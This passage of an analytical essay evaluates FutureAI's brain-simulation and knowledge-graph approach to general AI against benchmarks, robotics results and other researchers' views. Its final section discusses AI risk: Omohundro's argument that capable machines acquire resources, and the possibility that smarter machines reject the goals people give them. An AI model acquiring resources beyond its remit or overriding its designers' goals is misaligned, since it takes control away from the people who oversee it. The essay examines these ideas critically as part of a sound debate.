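| 10,000 | 25 trillion | About 8,300 times faster |

If every synapse counts, the desktop falls short by a factor of roughly a thousand to several thousand. The company argued that a simulation can leave out most synapses because they are redundant or waiting to store future memories. Depending on how many remain, it said, the machine ranges from more capable than the neocortex to "perhaps a hundred times slower". Many synapses may well do little at any given moment, as Simon says, but the desktop would be more capable than the neocortex only if the average neuron had about one synapse that matters. A neuron with so few connections could hardly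 combine information from different sources.

The spike estimate is also uncertain. At Simon's 2022 figure of one spike per neuron every two seconds, the neocortex would produce 8 billion spikes per second, and the desktop could not keep up even if each neuron had only one synapse.

Memory also limits the simulation. With a billion neurons in 128 gigabytes, each neuron gets about 128 bytes. If a synapse takes 8 bytes, half for the address of the receiving neuron and half for the weight, each neuron has room for at most 16 synapses. The company's other estimates were more cautious. In the version 1.0 announcement on PRWeb, it said a full emulation of the neocortex would take "as few as 160 servers", which suggests that one desktop is not enough.

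The test still demonstrated some useful engineering. The simulator saves a lot of computation by processing only the neurons that fire in a given interval, which let it handle a very large network on ordinary hardware. But the article doesn't mention any task that the billion neurons performed. Sallie's simulated world held only a few objects and words, so a lack of computing power probably didn't limit her.

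### Testing whether Sallie generalises

The demonstrations are reasonable evidence that the parts of Brain Simulator II work together on small problems, since Sallie needs vision, touch, memory and movement to push a block to a chosen place. But someone who writes both the learner and its world can keep adjusting each until they fit, perhaps unintentionally. The resulting system may fail with a hundred objects, or with one the programmer didn't anticipate.

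A better test would first freeze the code, then have someone outside the project design 100 new objects of various shapes and weights and count how many pushes Sallie needs to move each one to its goal. Sallie would go through the objects twice, once keeping everything she has learned and once with her triples erased before each new object. If she can generalise, she should need fewer and fewer pushes in the first run but not in the second. Repeating the test with thousands of objects would show whether she can still find the right memories as their number grows.

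Some objects should also be misleading. For example, a block with a hidden weight on one side looks familiar but rotates when Sallie pushes it in the middle. A good learner would notice after a push or two and change its expectations for that block without forgetting how ordinary ones behave. Simon's open-source simulator could be a good place to try this, though a tester would probably need Brain Simulator II, the last version whose developers described a working Sallie.

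## How the program compares with mainstream work on general AI

Nobody appears to have run FutureAI's software on the tests that other AI developers use, so there are no scores to compare. The comparison has to be based on how each group intends its approach to work, and on whether other systems have since done what Simon said they couldn't.

### Others with the same complaint

Other researchers share Simon's view that AI lacks common sense. In their essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis trace the problem back to John McCarthy's work in 1959. In their experiments, one OpenAI model responded as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth.

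Marcus and Davis want machines that reason explicitly about things and their properties, which is the purpose of the UKS. But they doubt that any single technique will be enough. They built a symbolic model of how people reason about containers when some information is missing. It had to cover objects, time, geometry, actions and the history of each object. They consider containers only a small part of the problem. A store of facts like "Fido is a dog" would need many additional mechanisms to reason about containers in this way.

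Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in April 2026 that today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system is considering. This idea is very close to Simon's "If I do this, that will happen." LeCun would have a neural network learn the model from video, audio and other noisy data, while Simon's programmers designed Sallie's model. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, about 500 times as much as FutureAI announced in 2022.

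Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), puts more weight on experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that an agent must keep learning throughout its life because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, but Simon thinks engineers could switch off the robot once it has learned enough. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI helps at first, but that general methods using more computation eventually work better. This criticism applies to Simon's hand-written modules.

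The UKS is probably most similar to Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. His team spent decades writing common-sense facts and rules by hand in a formal language. Simon hopes that his graph will learn and reorganise itself, but it has not yet done so on a scale close to Cyc's.

| Approach | Source of knowledge | How it learns | Scale | Can people read what it knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureAI | Programmers, users and Sallie's experience; more recently LLMs | Adds and reorganises links in a graph | Desktop computer; demonstrations with a few objects and words | Yes, link by link |
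| LLM-based systems | Mostly text and images that people made, plus practice on tasks | Makes many small changes to connection weights | Large data centres | Mostly no |
| Learned world models | Video, audio and other sensory data | Learns to predict what happens next | Large neural networks | Mostly no |
| Continual learning | The agent's own experience | Keeps changing its weights as it acts | Goal of a trillion connection weights on 20 watts | Mostly no |
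| Cyc | Experts | People add facts and rules; software draws conclusions | Millions of entries | Yes |

The clearest advantage of Simon's approach is that people can read the graph. If the program answers that Fido has four legs, a user can follow the links to see why and correct any wrong ones. An LLM's knowledge is spread across billions of connection weights, and its explanation of an answer may not match how it produced that answer.

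### Filling the graph with an LLM

By 2025 Simon was using LLMs to avoid entering facts by hand. In *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding*, he describes a major project to have them translate everyday English into links and queries for the UKS. He adds that LLMs can generate hundreds of facts about any concept.

Taking facts from an LLM is a sensible way to avoid decades of typing, but it fits poorly with Simon's view that a mind can't become intelligent by learning about words alone. The LLM's facts come mostly from text, and some will be false. Inheritance could also spread the errors, since a false statement about dogs would apply to every dog in the store, but the graph makes it easier to find such a mistake and fix it once.

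The project now needs to show what the graph adds. One way would be to ask an LLM the same questions with and without the graph, and count the errors the graph catches and those it introduces.

Vision was at an earlier stage. Simon wanted the software to turn a photo of a cat on a chair into a set of links, but the developers were still working with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

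### Can narrow AI grow into AGI?

In the version 1.0 announcement on PRWeb (2021), FutureAI said "today's narrow AI approaches cannot gradually expand to AGI." Simon was less certain later on the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, where he said neural networks might produce general intelligence.

He claimed in VentureBeat's *The gradual march to AGI* that AI systems can't merge information from several senses. That now looks wrong, since leading models take text and images together and can use both to direct a robot. He also claimed that no dataset could ever be big enough to prepare a system for completely unanticipated situations.

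The ARC-AGI tests were designed to measure something similar. In ARC-AGI-2, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%.

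Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, and took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score on these games doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

Even so, the scores are strong evidence against Simon's claim about unanticipated situations. He could reply that the games are simpler than life, or that the models are no longer narrow AI because developers have added tools and trial-and-error training. But the models are still neural networks trained on enormous datasets, and he had said that researchers must shift their focus away from ever-larger datasets to reach AGI.

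The adapter result is more favourable to Simon. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its earlier reasoning about a game. This fits his view that a mind needs a lasting record of its situation, although here the record is the model's own reasoning rather than a graph.

### A symbolic program with a score

AlexNot is a better guide than Sallie to what a small symbolic program can currently do, because its developers tested it on a public benchmark. Case and Danger describe the system in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the benchmark's example grids, and repeatedly modifies the most promising ones. Built-in pattern-matchers guide the search by recognizing basic ideas such as movement and counting.

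AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger say this is on par with the top three scores on the private puzzles in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. AlexNot and the best neural entry from that contest together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

The result supports Simon's belief that explicit symbols can greatly reduce the computing needed for reasoning. It is weaker support for replacing neural networks. Case and Danger conclude from the combined score that the two methods work better together than either alone, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

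FutureAI doesn't appear to have published a score for any of its systems on ARC-AGI or another public benchmark. Even a low score would be useful, because it would show what the graph can do with problems its programmers haven't seen.

### Predicting what objects will do

Simon's criticism ought to be strongest on physical reasoning. Ferrara (2026), in *DominoBench*, showed 30 models still pictures of two-dimensional chain reactions and asked who dies in each. In one picture, a ball sets off rows of dominoes, and a second ball drops into the bucket of a spiked seesaw above a person. Each picture is paired with another in which a small change reverses one person's fate. For example, widening the counterweight from 1.25 to 1.5 grid squares stops the seesaw from tipping.

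GPT-6 Astra was right about the person whose fate changes in 75% of pictures, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 61%. A model that gave the same answer for both pictures in a pair would score 50%. GPT-6 Astra predicted everyone's fate correctly in both pictures for only 39% of pairs, and Opus for 16%. When Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation, including speeds that a still picture can't show, Opus's accuracy on the person whose fate changes rose to 85% and GPT-6 Astra's to 80%. Giving Claude models the exact coordinates as text barely helped, so misreading the pictures doesn't explain most of their errors.

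These serious failures differ somewhat from the ones Simon describes. Four Claude models correctly judged the fate of 85–90% of the people for whom the small change made no difference. The models seem to predict the general course of a chain reaction reasonably well but fail to find and calculate the quantity that matters. Ferrara didn't test people, but a three-year-old would surely struggle to say whether a slightly wider counterweight stops a seesaw from tipping.

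Choosing what to try next is closer to a child's play with blocks. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tests whether models can identify when they have enough information to answer a question about, say, a sliding block, and which property to measure if they don't. The best of six open models made both decisions correctly for only 5.9% of image pairs. Some errors came from misreading measurements or not following the required answer format, and the study didn't include the leading closed models. Still, a system built around experimenting, like Sallie, might be able to exploit this weakness.

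Learned video models come closer to human accuracy on some physical predictions. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA2, a model from the line of research LeCun pursued at Meta. Given the start of each video, the model predicted whether two objects would touch. It was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people, but its answer differed from the human majority's in 26.4% of cases, while two groups of people disagreed in only 4.8%. V-JEPA2 did better than people with linked objects and worse with dominoes and rolling.

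The researchers had trained a small additional network on about 8,000 labelled examples of the task, an advantage the human participants presumably didn't have. Even so, V-JEPA2's video training let it observe objects but not push them. A system can apparently learn a good deal of physics without acting, though perhaps not the way people learn it.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots offer a more direct test of Simon's claim that a general intelligence needs a body to learn. In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain found that the main obstacle for most uses of robots was transfer to new objects and places. Every leading company working on the hardest tasks was adapting a model already trained on broad data.

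In September the robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. In each trial, a robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels, and Figure counted the trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without help. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure had already trained the model on the three chores in other places.

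Without its initial training on a large dataset of human behaviour, the same system succeeded only 9% of the time. This supports the practical version of Simon's argument, that records of bodies acting on objects are very useful. But the dataset recorded people, so the robot didn't have to gain all the experience itself.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *HomeBody*, letting OpenAI's Astra direct a humanoid robot in a kitchen it hadn't seen before, with no extra training for that kitchen. The robot first explored the room and built a three-dimensional model of it. When someone asked for their medicine, which was out of sight, the robot used its stored views to find the right drawer. It also gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons.

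HomeBody looks much like Simon's design. It has a lasting model of the robot's surroundings, including things out of view, and a library of ready-made skills such as picking things up and opening drawers. The main difference is that an LLM-based system supplies general knowledge and planning, where Simon would use the UKS. The public demonstration covers two tasks and gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence of reliability. It does suggest that a system can learn about kitchens mainly from text and images, then use that knowledge through a body it acquires later. Astra also learned from images, so it isn't a pure test of Simon's claim about learning from words alone, but having a body from the start now looks much less necessary than he thought.

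### Simon's forecasts

Simon told AI Time Journal in August 2020 that he expected AGI within the coming decade. He thought systems would gain abilities gradually while people argued about whether they counted as AGI. He predicted that most people would agree only after machines showed broad superhuman abilities, perhaps 10 or 20 years later.

Simon correctly predicted a dispute about AGI, though this was a fairly safe prediction because people already disagreed about what the term meant. In September 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Marcus responded to Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a system should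 complete at least eight. LeCun had said in April that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Simon's ten-year forecast is still open and looks much more plausible than it did in 2020. His definition of AGI covers every human intellectual task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores leave room for doubt about whether it meets that definition, but they don't settle the question, partly because many people would also fail some of the tasks.

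"Gradual" is right if it means that AGI has no obvious arrival date. LeCun made the same prediction in 2024, according to Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI*. But gradual progress can still be very fast, as the six-month rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. Simon also wrote in VentureBeat that nobody would notice as machines approached human-level intelligence, but senior figures at two of the largest AI companies announced it.

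Simon has been least accurate about how AGI would be developed. He expected companies to develop separate abilities, such as better vision or speech, and to combine them through a common data structure. Most of the progress has instead come from large neural networks. If AGI arrives by 2030, his timing will have been right, but that will not necessarily support his theory of intelligence.

### Would a machine want what people have?

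Simon is optimistic about the risks. He said on the podcast that designers will choose the goals of these machines, and proposed collecting, building and sharing knowledge. People fight over land, food and mates, but he thinks an AGI would want little that humans have except energy. He sees misuse by people as a real but short-lived danger, because it would require a machine smart enough to carry out a harmful plan but not smart enough to realise that the plan was a bad idea.

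Stephen Omohundro's well-known argument against this kind of optimism, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to acquire resources, because more resources usually help. A machine whose only goal was knowledge could always use another laboratory, telescope or data centre, all of which take up land and materials. Energy is also a large exception, since collecting more of it could mean covering farmland with solar panels. Simon himself said that people might become "about as interesting as trees" to such fast machines. That indifference might not protect people, who clear forests for land without having anything against trees.

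Simon could reply that designers can give a machine a limited goal, such as answering a particular set of questions within a fixed energy budget, and that gradual progress gives them time to correct mistakes. He also expects advanced machines to explore space, where energy is plentiful. These answers are reasonable, but they make safety depend on designers choosing the right limits and on machines keeping to them. Simon (2020) did call for a frank discussion of what goals people want AGI to achieve.

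His view of misuse is harder to defend. If designers choose a machine's goals, a malicious designer can choose harmful ones, and a smarter machine will be better at achieving them. Misuse would end on its own only if smarter machines began to reject the goals people gave them, but then they might also reject the goal of sharing knowledge.
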